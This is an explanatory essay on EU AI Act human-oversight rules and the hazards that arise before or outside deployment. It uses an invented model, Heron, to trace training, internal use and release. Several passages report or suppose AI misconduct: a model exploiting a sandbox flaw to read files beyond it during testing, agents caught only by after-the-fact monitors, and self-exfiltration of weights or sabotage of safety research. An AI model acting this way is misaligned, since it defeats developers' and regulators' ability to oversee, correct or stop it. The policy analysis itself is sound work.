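# Human oversight duties on AI deployers and the risks that arise before or outside deployment

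## The life of a model and the legal roles around it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means the arrangements that let people understand, monitor, override or stop an AI system. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, came into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions apply in stages. Its rules for "high-risk" systems cover certain sensitive uses, such as ranking job applicants or scoring borrowers. Under these rules, an organisation that uses such a system, which the Act calls a "deployer", must assign competent people to oversee it.

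The oversight duty presupposes that somebody is using the system. Some of the hazards that most worry researchers who study the largest models can arise without such use, for example while a developer is training a model or while its staff work with a version that no customer has seen. A model might copy itself to outside computers. A developer might publish a model for anyone to download and then have no control over what happens to it. European law may cover these cases, chiefly through duties on the companies that build models, but how far it does so depends on which legal role each party has and when that role begins.

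### From training run to customer

Take an invented model, Heron, from an invented developer in California that sells to Europe.

To create Heron, the developer first gathers and cleans an enormous body of text, images and code. It then starts pre-training, running the data through a network of simple computing units while an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between them whenever the network makes mistakes. Those connection strengths are called weights. Physically, the model is a file of weights, and anyone with a copy can run it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

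At this point the developer's engineers monitor the run by following the error rate and testing saved copies, and they or their managers can halt it. If the developer rents its chips, the owner of the data centre could in principle cut the power, but it doesn't evaluate the model. Regulators may know that Heron exists. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's life starts with the large pre-training run. A provider that expects to use more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training must notify the Commission within two weeks. Above that figure the law presumes "systemic risk", meaning a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The notice mainly covers how much computing the developer expects to use and how it made the estimate, so the Commission learns the size of the model but very little about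 how it behaves.

Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge but no consistent way of responding. In post-training, the developer shapes the model's behaviour by training it further on chosen examples and by reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs the developer wants and penalises others. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, so training and testing overlap considerably.

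Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives a fair idea of the testing routine at a large American developer. Staff took snapshots of the model at various points in training and also had a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. They ran most of the evaluations in-house and engaged outside evaluators to test different iterations. The outside findings contributed to the launch decision, which the company made. One outside partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files beyond it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity, but no customer's supervisor could have caught it.

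The developer's own staff use Heron before it goes on sale, sometimes for months. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before release, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). The work may also be sensitive. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists AI research, generating training data, safety research and maintaining core infrastructure among the tasks that matter most.

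An internal version of a model may have fewer safeguards than the public one and far wider permissions. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists examples of these permissions, including reading a company's private code, altering experimental code and launching training runs. Safeguards can be lighter internally because the users are employees and the company controls the environment. Outsiders mostly have to guess how light they are in practice. Stix and colleagues called their own account of internal safeguards speculative because evidence was lacking.

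Inside a company, staff may see what an AI agent has done only when it is too late to stop it. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade publication, reported on a monitor that OpenAI ran over its internal coding agents for five months, covering tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them deliberate tests by staff, and none reached the highest level of severity. But the monitor worked after the fact, so staff could not use it to stop an agent's action.

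Anthropic ran a 24-hour review of its Mythos Preview model before wider internal use of it as an agent. The most concerning behaviour emerged only in the monitored use that followed, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. People outside the company are less able to detect such behaviour than those who review the model beforehand or monitor its use. Kwon and Casper argue that regulators cannot reliably find out for themselves which internal systems exist, let alone what staff do with them.

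When the developer releases Heron, it can either keep the model on computers it controls or publish the weights. If it keeps the model on its own computers, it can sell access through a chat page or an API, which lets other programs call the model. It can then log requests, add filters, close accounts and withdraw the model altogether. Open-weight models bring research and commercial benefits, especially to people with few resources. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that their safeguards are easier to remove, that people can run them where nobody is monitoring, and that a developer cannot recall them.

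Finally, a software firm in Lyon builds Heron into a tool that ranks job applicants, and a hospital in Rotterdam buys it. Hiring is a high-risk use, so the hospital gives one of its recruiters the training and authority to oversee the tool. She can spot errors that the developer in California cannot, such as a nurse with fifteen years' experience ranked last, and she can overrule the ranking or have the hospital stop using the tool. She is probably the best safeguard available for this kind of error. But she cannot see how Heron behaved in training or what another copy is doing on the developer's network.

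### Models, systems and the people who answer for them

Strictly speaking, the hospital uses a system that contains Heron, rather than Heron itself. Under *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, a model is an essential component of a system and becomes a system only when somebody adds further parts, such as a user interface. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. The parts around a model can change while its weights stay the same. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model, which Anthropic offers to the general public with one set of safeguards and to vetted customers with looser ones.

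The distinction between models and systems decides which rules apply. In law, only systems have deployers, and the duty of human oversight concerns high-risk systems. A separate set of rules covers general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other firms can build into many different products. Those rules bind only the provider, as the European Commission explains in its answers to questions about the Act.

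Under *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, a provider is whoever develops a model or a system, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name. Putting a system into service under one's own name also counts, whether or not the provider charges for it. So the Californian developer is the provider of Heron, and the firm in Lyon is the provider of the ranking tool. Large groups may give the role to a subsidiary. For example, Anthropic Ireland, Limited is the provider of Anthropic's general-purpose models in the European Economic Area.

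Someone who heavily modifies a model can also become a provider. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission suggests that a company becomes the provider of a modified version of Heron if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If the original provider develops Heron further, the Commission treats the result as the same model, even if it is marketed under a new name.

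A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The hospital is therefore a deployer, but a man who asks Heron at home to plan his holiday is not. The lawmakers seem to have avoided the word "user" because it and related terms, such as "end user" and "professional user", already have meanings in other EU laws (Yesiltuna, 2026). An employer that only buys licences for its staff to use a model already on the European market does not become the model's provider and need not check that the model complies with the Act.

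These roles arise when a model or system is placed on the market or when a system is put into service. Placing on the market is the first supply of a model or system for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. Selling access through an API counts, and a free download can too. Putting into service, which applies only to systems, is the supply of a system for first use, either directly to a deployer or for the supplier's own use in the EU, for the purpose the provider intended. A model that is not part of a system can therefore only be placed on the market, and how far that term covers a model that never leaves its developer is disputed.

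The Act's term "deployer" is easy to confuse with developers' term "deployment". "Deployer" is a legal status with particular duties, whereas "deployment" describes an activity, which is any operational use of a model, including by its developer. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Charnock and colleagues object to "exclusively", with some reason, because a model can be on public sale while also writing the training code for its successor. They count any model that a developer uses for such privileged work as internally deployed.

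Read literally, the EU AI Act's definition might make a developer the deployer of its own internal system, since its staff use the system under its authority. But Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before release, and the Act covers a deployer in California only if someone uses the system's output in the EU. Even a developer that the Act covers would owe the specific duty of human oversight only for a high-risk use. The list of high-risk uses includes sorting job applications but not writing the code that trains the next Heron, although an error in that code might affect every later customer.

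### Hazards without a deployer

During training and testing, before any sale, a model may acquire dangerous abilities or habits, or interfere with the computers around it. During internal deployment, a model with wide permissions may sabotage or damage the developer's own work, including safety research and the training of later models. In self-exfiltration, a model would copy its own weights to computers outside the developer's control, where the developer could no longer shut it off. Once a developer has published a model's weights, other people can remove the safeguards and run copies that nobody oversees.

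Stage by stage, Heron's position looks like this:

| Stage | Is there a deployer? | Who could intervene? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and post-training | No | The developer; in principle, the owner of the computers |
| Testing before release | No | The developer; outside testers can only warn it |
| Use by the developer's staff | Perhaps the developer itself, but with an oversight duty only for high-risk uses | The developer |
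| Release through a service | Yes, once an organisation uses a system built on Heron; private users do not count | The provider, by adding filters, closing accounts or withdrawing the model |
| Release as downloadable weights | Sometimes: an organisation that runs Heron in a system is one, a hobbyist is not | Whoever holds a copy, and only for that copy |
| Use by a customer | Yes, the hospital | The hospital's overseer; the firm in Lyon; the developer too, if the tool runs through its service |

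## 2018–2021: Human oversight written for systems in use

The hospital's duty to put a trained recruiter in charge of its ranking tool comes from a series of EU policy papers. The European Commission's first AI strategy, from 2018, did not yet use the words "human oversight". Griesel and Matschak (2025) trace the idea through these papers in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*. They find only its beginnings in the 2018 strategy, such as the demand that people be able to retrace how a system reached a decision. A year later, a group of experts described the idea in detail for the first time.

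### The expert group's three forms of oversight

On 8 April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, set up by the Commission, presented its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The Guidelines list seven requirements for a trustworthy AI system, the first of which is "human agency and oversight". Agency means that a system should help people make their own informed decisions and should not manipulate or deceive them. Oversight means that people can supervise the system, and the Guidelines describe three ways to do this.

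With a human *in the loop*, a person can intervene in every decision. At the hospital, the recruiter would check the ranking before any applicant heard back. With a human *on the loop*, the tool runs by itself while the recruiter monitors it and steps in when something looks wrong. A human *in command* oversees the system's overall activity and decides whether and when to use it. The hospital's management, for example, might keep the tool for administrative jobs but stop using it for nursing jobs.

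The expert group's definition of on-the-loop oversight extends beyond use to include intervention while engineers are still designing the system. The group also regarded oversight as one safeguard among several, and Griesel and Matschak point out that intensive testing could therefore make up for a lack of human supervision. This matters for a model in training, because its developer can test it even though no recruiter is watching over it.

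The Guidelines were not binding. In July 2020 the group turned them into a checklist that developers and deployers could use to assess themselves. By then the Commission had taken up the group's ideas in a White Paper, which called for companies to consider oversight when designing a product and to maintain it throughout the system's life cycle. The paper's examples were narrower, because they all described oversight of a system in use. A person might have to approve an output before it took effect, or might review it afterwards and reverse it. Someone might watch the system as it ran and switch it off if necessary. Designers might also build in limits at which the system would hand the decision to a human, though these too would take effect only once the system was running.

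### How Articles 14 and 26 divide the work

In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act. *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act* (Enqvist, 2023) describes the proposal's requirement for human oversight of AI as the first in European law to be general and sharply worded. Article 14 of the proposal required companies to design high-risk systems so that people could oversee them effectively while the systems were in use. That requirement omitted the White Paper's reference to the whole life cycle.

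The proposal also gave duties to "users", its word for what the final Act calls deployers. Users had to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs. If they suspected it posed a risk, they had to suspend it and tell the provider. They remained free to organise their own staff, and no article obliged them to choose trained people for human oversight.

In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed that deployers, to the extent that they controlled a system, should themselves carry out oversight in accordance with Article 14, using qualified and trained staff with the necessary resources. That would have made Article 14 a standard for deployers as well as for providers. In negotiations, the Parliament, the Council and the Commission instead agreed on a separate, narrower duty to assign suitable people, now in Article 26.

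The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14*, from July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them "during the period in which they are in use". The article does not oblige deployers to oversee their systems, although people often write that it does. The provider may build the necessary measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. Either way, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and bring the system to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something similar. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests.

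The article's strictest rule concerns remote biometric identification, such as when a camera system matches a face in a crowd to a name. Two competent people must normally confirm the match separately before the deployer acts on it. Even this rule is written as a requirement for the measures that the provider builds in or specifies.

*Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also follow the instructions, monitor the system and normally keep its logs for at least six months. If a deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and alert the provider and the authorities. The EU has postponed these duties. Once they apply, the hospital will also have to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help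 make decisions about them.

The boundary between the two articles is partly unsettled. Article 26 does not mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that a deployer must make its overseers aware of the problem, as far as the deployer controls the causes. They present this as a plausible reading of the two articles together, and no court has yet tested it.

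### The case for a duty on the deployer

Laux and Ruschemeier trace the emphasis on providers to European product safety law, which mainly addresses manufacturers. The manufacturer of an industrial saw, for example, fits a guard and an emergency stop and writes the manual, because only the manufacturer can change the design. The workshop that buys the saw decides who operates it and whether that person is rested enough to do so. The AI Act treats high-risk systems in much the same way. Griesel and Matschak conclude that the Act gives responsibility to the two parties who can most effectively ensure oversight, the provider on the technical side and the deployer on the organisational side.

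The best argument for a duty on the deployer is that much of what an overseer needs to know is available only where people use the system. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring tool whose provider has set a fairness threshold: the tool should select candidates from a minority group at no less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Suppose that ten men and ten women apply, and the tool picks four men and three women for interview. The ratio of the two selection rates is

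(3/10) ÷ (4/10) = 0.75,

which is below the threshold. But one more woman on the list would bring the ratio to 1, and somebody who has read the applications may reasonably conclude that the selection was fair. The opposite can happen too. A shortlist might meet the 80% threshold and still break EU non-discrimination law, which has so far relied less on statistics than on context. The provider can't settle such questions in advance. The hospital's recruiter has the applications in front of her, knows what the ward needs, and can phone the nurse whom the tool ranked last.

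She can also intervene in time, since a ranking does little harm until someone acts on it and the hospital can hold back its invitations for a day while she investigates a problem. The hospital also controls several causes of automation bias, including her workload and training, which the provider can hardly influence from a distance.

Griesel and Matschak warn that if the provider chooses the wrong oversight measures or builds them badly, this directly weakens the deployer's ability to oversee the system. They also find the staffing duty vague because it does not specify how many qualified people a deployer needs or whether the deployer may give the job to an outside firm. They doubt that so much flexibility suits high-risk systems.

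### Four conditions for a deployer's duty

A deployer's duty of oversight can protect people only if four things are true at once:

- A deployer exists.
- The system is in use.
- The law classes that use as high-risk.
- The overseer can see the harm coming and stop it in time.

The argument that the duty leaves a gap is, at bottom, that some serious hazards arise where these conditions fail.

The hiring tool can meet all of these conditions. The hospital is a deployer, and the tool is in use from the day the hospital gives it real applications. Whether the use is high-risk depends on the tool's purpose. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, contrasts a chat interface that answers employees' general questions with a system that ranks job applicants. Both could run on Heron, but the oversight duty would apply only to the ranking system.

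Providers can exempt some systems from the high-risk class if they judge that the systems pose no significant risk. Laux and Ruschemeier object that this self-assessment neglects automation bias, since a tool meant only to support a human decision can still sway it. However, the exemption excludes systems that profile people, so a provider would find it hard to claim for a tool that scores individual applicants.

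Whether the recruiter can see and stop the harm depends on the details. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for designing human oversight, uses the example of a system that assesses recorded job interviews. One part transcribes what applicants say on video. Another, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, scores each new one from 0 to 100 per cent for how well they fit the job. The risk is that the system underrates how suitable a person or a whole group is.

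Suppose the Rotterdam hospital bought this system. If the recruiter watched a strong interview and then saw a score of 20 per cent, she could spot a mistake about that applicant. To discover that the system marked down a whole group, she would need figures for many more applicants than she could interview in an afternoon. She would have time to check individual scores only if the hospital waited for her before rejecting anyone, rather than letting the system send rejections overnight. This is a good reason to place a duty on the hospital, since only the hospital can organise its own work.

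Five weeks into pre-training, Heron has no deployer, because it is not yet part of any system, and the Act excludes the engineers' own tests of saved copies.

Heron is also not in use in the sense of Article 14, which covers risks that emerge when people use a system for its intended purpose or misuse it in foreseeable ways. Griesel and Matschak note that the article does affect the design stage, since providers have to plan most oversight measures before anyone uses the system. But a stop button is meant for halting the finished system, and Article 14 has no rule on when the developer should halt a training run.

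The high-risk classification does not apply because Heron has no specific purpose yet. It might be used to rank nurses, write code or plan holidays. The developer's engineers can halt the run, and they may notice a dangerous ability if their tests reveal it, but no deployer has assigned them to watch for harm and stop it. A deployer will assign that task to the recruiter in Rotterdam, who may not hear of Heron for another year.

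An overseer can catch some faults that arise in training once the model is in use. If Heron learned in training to undervalue applicants with career breaks, the recruiter might well notice. A defender of deployer duties could argue that this is enough, because training by itself hurts nobody and faults will come to light in use. This argument is much weaker when a model interferes with the computers around it, as Anthropic's did when it read files outside its sandbox during testing, before any customer had it. It is also weak for abilities that appear only when someone asks for them. A recruiter who sees only rankings will never find out that the same model can help somebody write malicious software.

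A better reply is that nobody meant Article 26 to cover training, and that the Act has other rules for that, notably the duties Article 55 places on providers of the most capable models. The gap argument can therefore prove that even perfect deployers could not protect people from certain hazards, but not that the law leaves those hazards uncovered.

### How well people oversee AI in practice

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) collected 41 policy documents from around the world that require or recommend such oversight. Of these, 23 were laws or bills, eight were policy guidance, and ten concerned two controversial kinds of risk assessment in the United States, those used in criminal justice and in child welfare. Some of the policies restrict fully automated decisions, while others require a human to make the final decision or carry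 out a "meaningful" review.

Green then compared what these policies expect of people with research on how people work with algorithms. Green found that the vast majority of that research suggests people cannot reliably perform any of the expected oversight functions. Green also argued that the policies cause harm by giving agencies a false sense of security when adopting faulty algorithms and by letting vendors and agencies shift the blame to junior staff.

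Green's article reviews other people's studies, so it does not give a single failure rate for overseers. It deals mainly with public bodies, although Green thinks much of the analysis applies elsewhere. It also uses "human oversight" narrowly, to mean the judgement a person makes when an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. This narrow definition is less of a limitation here because the hospital's recruiter does something very close to that.

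Several experiments and field studies fit Green's conclusion. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants anchored on a score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them. The book also cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. In a 2018 study by Stevenson, by contrast, judges in Kentucky at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but later drifted back to their earlier practice. Following an algorithm too closely is therefore only one of the ways people and algorithms fail to work together as planned.

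More encouraging evidence comes from hiring. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) studies Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, whose recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, an AI recommender has first shown them a list of candidates, which they can check or skip. The study covers 58,765 jobs between April 2023 and July 2025, for which recruiters contacted about 1.35 million candidates.

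Kaya and Bogers measured gender fairness by comparing women's and men's chances of selection among qualified candidates. This measure refines the ratio in the interview example, which ignores qualifications. Recruiters working without the AI's recommendations produced fairer lists than the AI did alone. Recruiters who looked at the AI's suggestions first and then searched for more candidates themselves produced the fairest lists.

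The result needs some caution because the two sets of jobs may have differed from the start. Recruiters chose when to look at the recommendations, often based on the job's industry or how difficult it seemed. Jobindex also hides candidates' names, photos and gender from its recruiters, and an employer that shows this information might get different results. The study measured gender balance, not whether the recruiters found the best people, and Jobindex does not know whom the companies hired. One of the two researchers works for Jobindex.

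Even so, the study is a counterexample to the view that adding a human achieves nothing. One possible explanation is that the Danish recruiters did part of the work themselves instead of only approving or rejecting the AI's answers. This probably kept them alert and gave them other candidates to compare with the AI's. Kaya and Bogers also cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua, which found that better AI can make recruiters less careful. Experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI, but with a higher-quality one they performed worse than inexperienced colleagues. If this holds more widely, overseers could become less useful as AI improves, even as employers become more inclined to trust both the overseers and the AI.

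An authority would have trouble finding out whether the hospital's oversight worked. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, defines oversight as "effective" if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for example by preventing harm or promoting fairness (EDPS, 2025). Testing against this demanding standard would require knowing what would have happened without the overseer. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) describe a trade-off between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and resource-intensive experiments in the many different settings where people oversee AI.

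According to the IAPP, companies tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that this satisfies Article 26. Official technical standards could require more, but they have been slow to arrive. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, issued a non-binding guide to human oversight to help companies in the meantime.

Courts would face similar difficulties. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that one bad decision rarely proves automation bias, because a pattern emerges only over a series of decisions. They suggest that experts could examine the records instead, including the time stamps. If the recruiter had approved forty rankings in four minutes, a court would have some reason to doubt that she had read them.

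In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice asked whether the score had been decisive for the final decision. If so, the decision could count as automated under EU data protection law, even if a bank employee formally had the power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier infer that a company could fulfil its oversight duties under the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under data protection law.

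Green proposes moving part of the scrutiny earlier. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify the decision in writing and produce evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. It could go ahead only after public review and approval. A similar rule for the hospital might require a trial with its own recruiters before it used the ranking tool on real applications. That would probably catch more errors than a line in a job description. But the check would still begin when an organisation wants to use a finished system, which is too late to prevent problems that arose during Heron's training.

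## 2021–2024: General-purpose models and the shift of duties to their providers

Articles 14 and 26 cover the hospital's ranking tool because of its purpose. The Commission organised its whole 2021 proposal by purpose, so a system for ranking job applicants would face strict rules, while one for sorting holiday photos would face almost none. The Commission expected no more than 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024), an account of the negotiations published about a month after they ended.

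Heron has no single purpose, so it had no place in this scheme. The proposal mentioned suppliers of pre-trained models only in a recital, which asked them to cooperate "as appropriate" with the providers and users of AI systems. Kutterer explains that the Commission expected anyone building a high-risk system to get the necessary information from its suppliers. The Commission mostly had in mind narrow models, such as image classifiers. A firm that buys a model for spotting tumours on X-rays can ask the seller how often it misses one. If the firm in Lyon asks the Californian developer how fairly Heron ranks nurses, the developer may never have tested that and has little reason to do so for one small customer.

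Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, listed the proposal's heavy reliance on intended purpose as one of its shortcomings. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) pointed to the underlying difficulty that general-purpose systems have many possible uses, including some their developers never intended.

### The Council keeps to high-risk uses

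Member states chair the Council of the EU in six-month turns, and three successive governments tried to settle how the law should treat general-purpose AI. Slovenia proposed leaving it out. Its November 2021 draft stated that such systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose" (Open Future, *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope*, 2021). This was logically consistent, but it would have left the firm in Lyon responsible for faults in a model it had not trained and could not inspect.

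France reversed course in 2022 and extended some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems that might serve high-risk uses. The Czech presidency kept this idea but postponed the details. Under the position the Council adopted on 6 December 2022, certain high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems only after the Commission had specified how in a separate legal act. According to the Council's press release, *Council of EU* (2022), this had to wait because the Commission would first have to consult, assess the impact, and consider what was technically feasible. Kutterer adds the political reason that postponement avoided a clash between member states whose views were moving apart.

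Kutterer also points out that because the duties still depended on high-risk use, a developer could have avoided them by prohibiting such uses in its terms. One sentence in Heron's terms of use forbidding customers to use it for recruitment might have been enough. The Council's approach would also have done little about a model that broke out of its test environment, since a breakout is unrelated to high-risk uses such as hiring or credit scoring.

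Even so, the employers' federation BusinessEurope thought the Council had gone too far, objecting that broad rules for general-purpose systems contradicted the logic of a risk-based law. On this view, a general-purpose model becomes dangerous only when someone uses it for something dangerous, and the law should address that person.

OpenAI released ChatGPT six days before the Council settled its position. The service had more than 100 million users by January 2023, and its popularity surprised EU legislators, as Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) describe in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*. The Council had already fixed its mandate, but the Parliament was behind schedule and could still respond.

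### Parliament writes rules for the model itself

On 14 June 2023 the Parliament adopted its amendments by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. They included a new Article 28b on "foundation models", the Parliament's name for models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The article applied to the model itself, whether the provider sold it separately, built it into a product or gave it away.

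Before releasing Heron, its provider would have had to show that it had identified and reduced foreseeable risks to health, safety, basic rights, democracy, the rule of law and the environment. It would have had to do this work before and throughout development, with the help of independent experts, and document any risks it could not remove. Other paragraphs covered training data quality, energy use and registration in an EU database. The provider would also have had to achieve appropriate levels of safety, predictability and "corrigibility", which in AI research means that people can correct a model or shut it down without the model resisting.

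The Parliament went further in a separate article of general principles. The article would have required everyone covered by the law to make their best efforts to develop and use AI systems and foundation models in line with "human agency and oversight", the first of the expert group's seven requirements from 2019. Under this principle, people should be able to control and oversee the systems and models appropriately. The draft law therefore applied human oversight to models for a time, but only as a principle that providers would fulfil by following the more specific rules.

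The Parliament also wanted an AI Office to set thresholds for "large training runs" and keep a record of the known ones. This would have given a public body some knowledge of a model like Heron during its training.

The case for Article 28b was partly about fairness. Parliament pointed out in its text that a firm like the one in Lyon has no control over how a developer builds its model and little bargaining power to demand changes. Leaving the problem to such firms is also inefficient. If Heron has a flaw, hundreds of products may inherit it, and hundreds of companies would have to discover it separately, whereas the developer could fix it once.

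Opponents objected to the burden on providers. The law firm Fieldfisher, in *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*, called the obligations in the May 2023 draft extremely far-reaching and complex. It thought models such as GPT-3 and Google's PaLM 2 would probably have had to leave the market immediately if the draft had already been law.

A second objection was that a provider cannot foresee how people will use a general model, and so cannot assess the harm in advance. This is a good argument in the case of the nurses in Rotterdam, because whether Heron ranks them fairly depends on the instructions the firm in Lyon gives it, the data it receives and what the recruiter does with the result. The argument is weaker for an ability to write malicious software or break out of a sandbox. A developer can test for those abilities without knowing who its customers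 will be, and the Californian developer is probably the only party in the chain with the access and computing power to do it well.

### France, Germany and Italy object

Negotiators from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission had to reconcile the two approaches in the autumn of 2023. On 18 November, less than three weeks before the final round, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against binding rules for foundation models. They argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI and not in the technology itself, as Agence Europe reported in *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. They concluded that legislation should concentrate on systems and their uses.

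The three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for the models, in the paper that Reuters quoted in *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (Inquirer Technology, 2023). Developers would publish technical data sheets describing each model, its intended uses and the results of studies on bias. Authorities could impose sanctions only after repeated breaches of the code.

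Industrial policy also mattered. Two European developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had pressed for lighter rules. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, because a developer of any size needs lawyers, documentation and safety tests. A law meant to restrain the largest American companies could therefore have protected them from smaller European competitors.

The cost argument has to include the European companies that buy models as well as those that build them. If Heron's provider does not document the model, the firm in Lyon has to investigate it at its own expense or build its product without knowing the model's weaknesses. Kutterer similarly argues that the eventual compromise placed duties on a few companies but benefited everyone who builds on their models. Lawmakers can also reduce the burden on small developers by reserving the most expensive duties for the largest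 models, as they eventually did.

Without outside checks or early sanctions, a developer could sign a voluntary or nearly voluntary code and change very little. AI experts sent the German government a letter of concern on 28 November. The Parliament continued to insist on rules in the law itself. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, had acknowledged on 15 November that leaving the matter to later acts might break the deadlock, but said the Parliament did not want this.

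### From the November draft to the December deal

Spain, which then held the presidency, sought a compromise. Its draft of 28 November is in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note to the member states' ambassadors. The presidency argued that the Council and the Parliament shared the same concerns but had focused on different points in the chain from model to product. It proposed a few legally binding duties for all general-purpose models, further binding duties for those with systemic risk, and the codes of practice that the three governments wanted, which providers could use to show that they complied.

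The presidency also proposed that a new AI Office within the Commission supervise the models, while national authorities would continue to supervise AI systems, as they do other products. This made sense for a market with a handful of very large developers, because 27 national authorities could hardly each have hired the specialists needed to examine the same model.

Negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023, and the Act received its final form in June 2024. Three changes between the November draft and the adopted law affect the hazards discussed here:

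- The draft presumed that a model had "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The final figure is 10²⁵, which brings in more models.
- The draft required every provider of a general-purpose model to evaluate it. The final Act requires this only for models with systemic risk.
- The draft covered systemic risks from "the placing on the market, putting into service or use" of a model. The final text dropped "putting into service" and added "development".

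The agreement was therefore stricter than the draft for the largest models and more lenient for the rest. The third change matters most for training because it made the law refer explicitly to risks that arise before anyone uses a model.

### What 10²⁵ operations amount to

According to Kutterer, negotiators discussed thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁶ operations. The threshold applies to the total number of operations used in training, regardless of how fast the chips perform them.

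A common rule of thumb estimates the total for a language model as

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

The parameters are, in practice, the model's weights, and the tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. To process one token, the computer performs about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. It then takes about four more to work out how to adjust the weights, for a total of about six operations per weight for each token.

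Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters in its largest version, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵.

This is almost four times the legal threshold of 10²⁵, which the run would have passed after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through. Under the November draft, its training would not have triggered the presumption. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same text would need about 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below even the final threshold.

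Lawmakers liked this measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, from the planned size of the model and the amount of text it will use, whereas nobody knows for certain what the model will be able to do. But computing power is only a rough guide to ability, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. Kutterer pointed out that smaller models trained on more and better data were already outperforming larger ones, and expected any fixed threshold to become less useful over time.

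### Classification, notification and documentation

Under Article 51 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Technical tests can establish this, and the Act presumes it for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Its criteria include how many businesses and individuals use the model.

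The Commission can change the threshold and add other indicators as technology develops. It may need to, because high-impact capabilities are defined relative to the most advanced models, while the threshold is fixed at 10²⁵. Kutterer also criticizes the central definitions as circular. A systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, which are those of the most advanced models, so it is unclear how dangerous a capability has to be.

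Under Article 52, Heron's provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, and it may argue in the same notice that Heron, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission finds the argument insufficient, the classification stands. Kutterer compares this with the EU's law on large online platforms, under which a company must go to court to dispute its designation. Lawmakers may have allowed an easier challenge because they knew so little about the risks of these models. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* notes that the Commission must also publish and update a list of the models with systemic risk.

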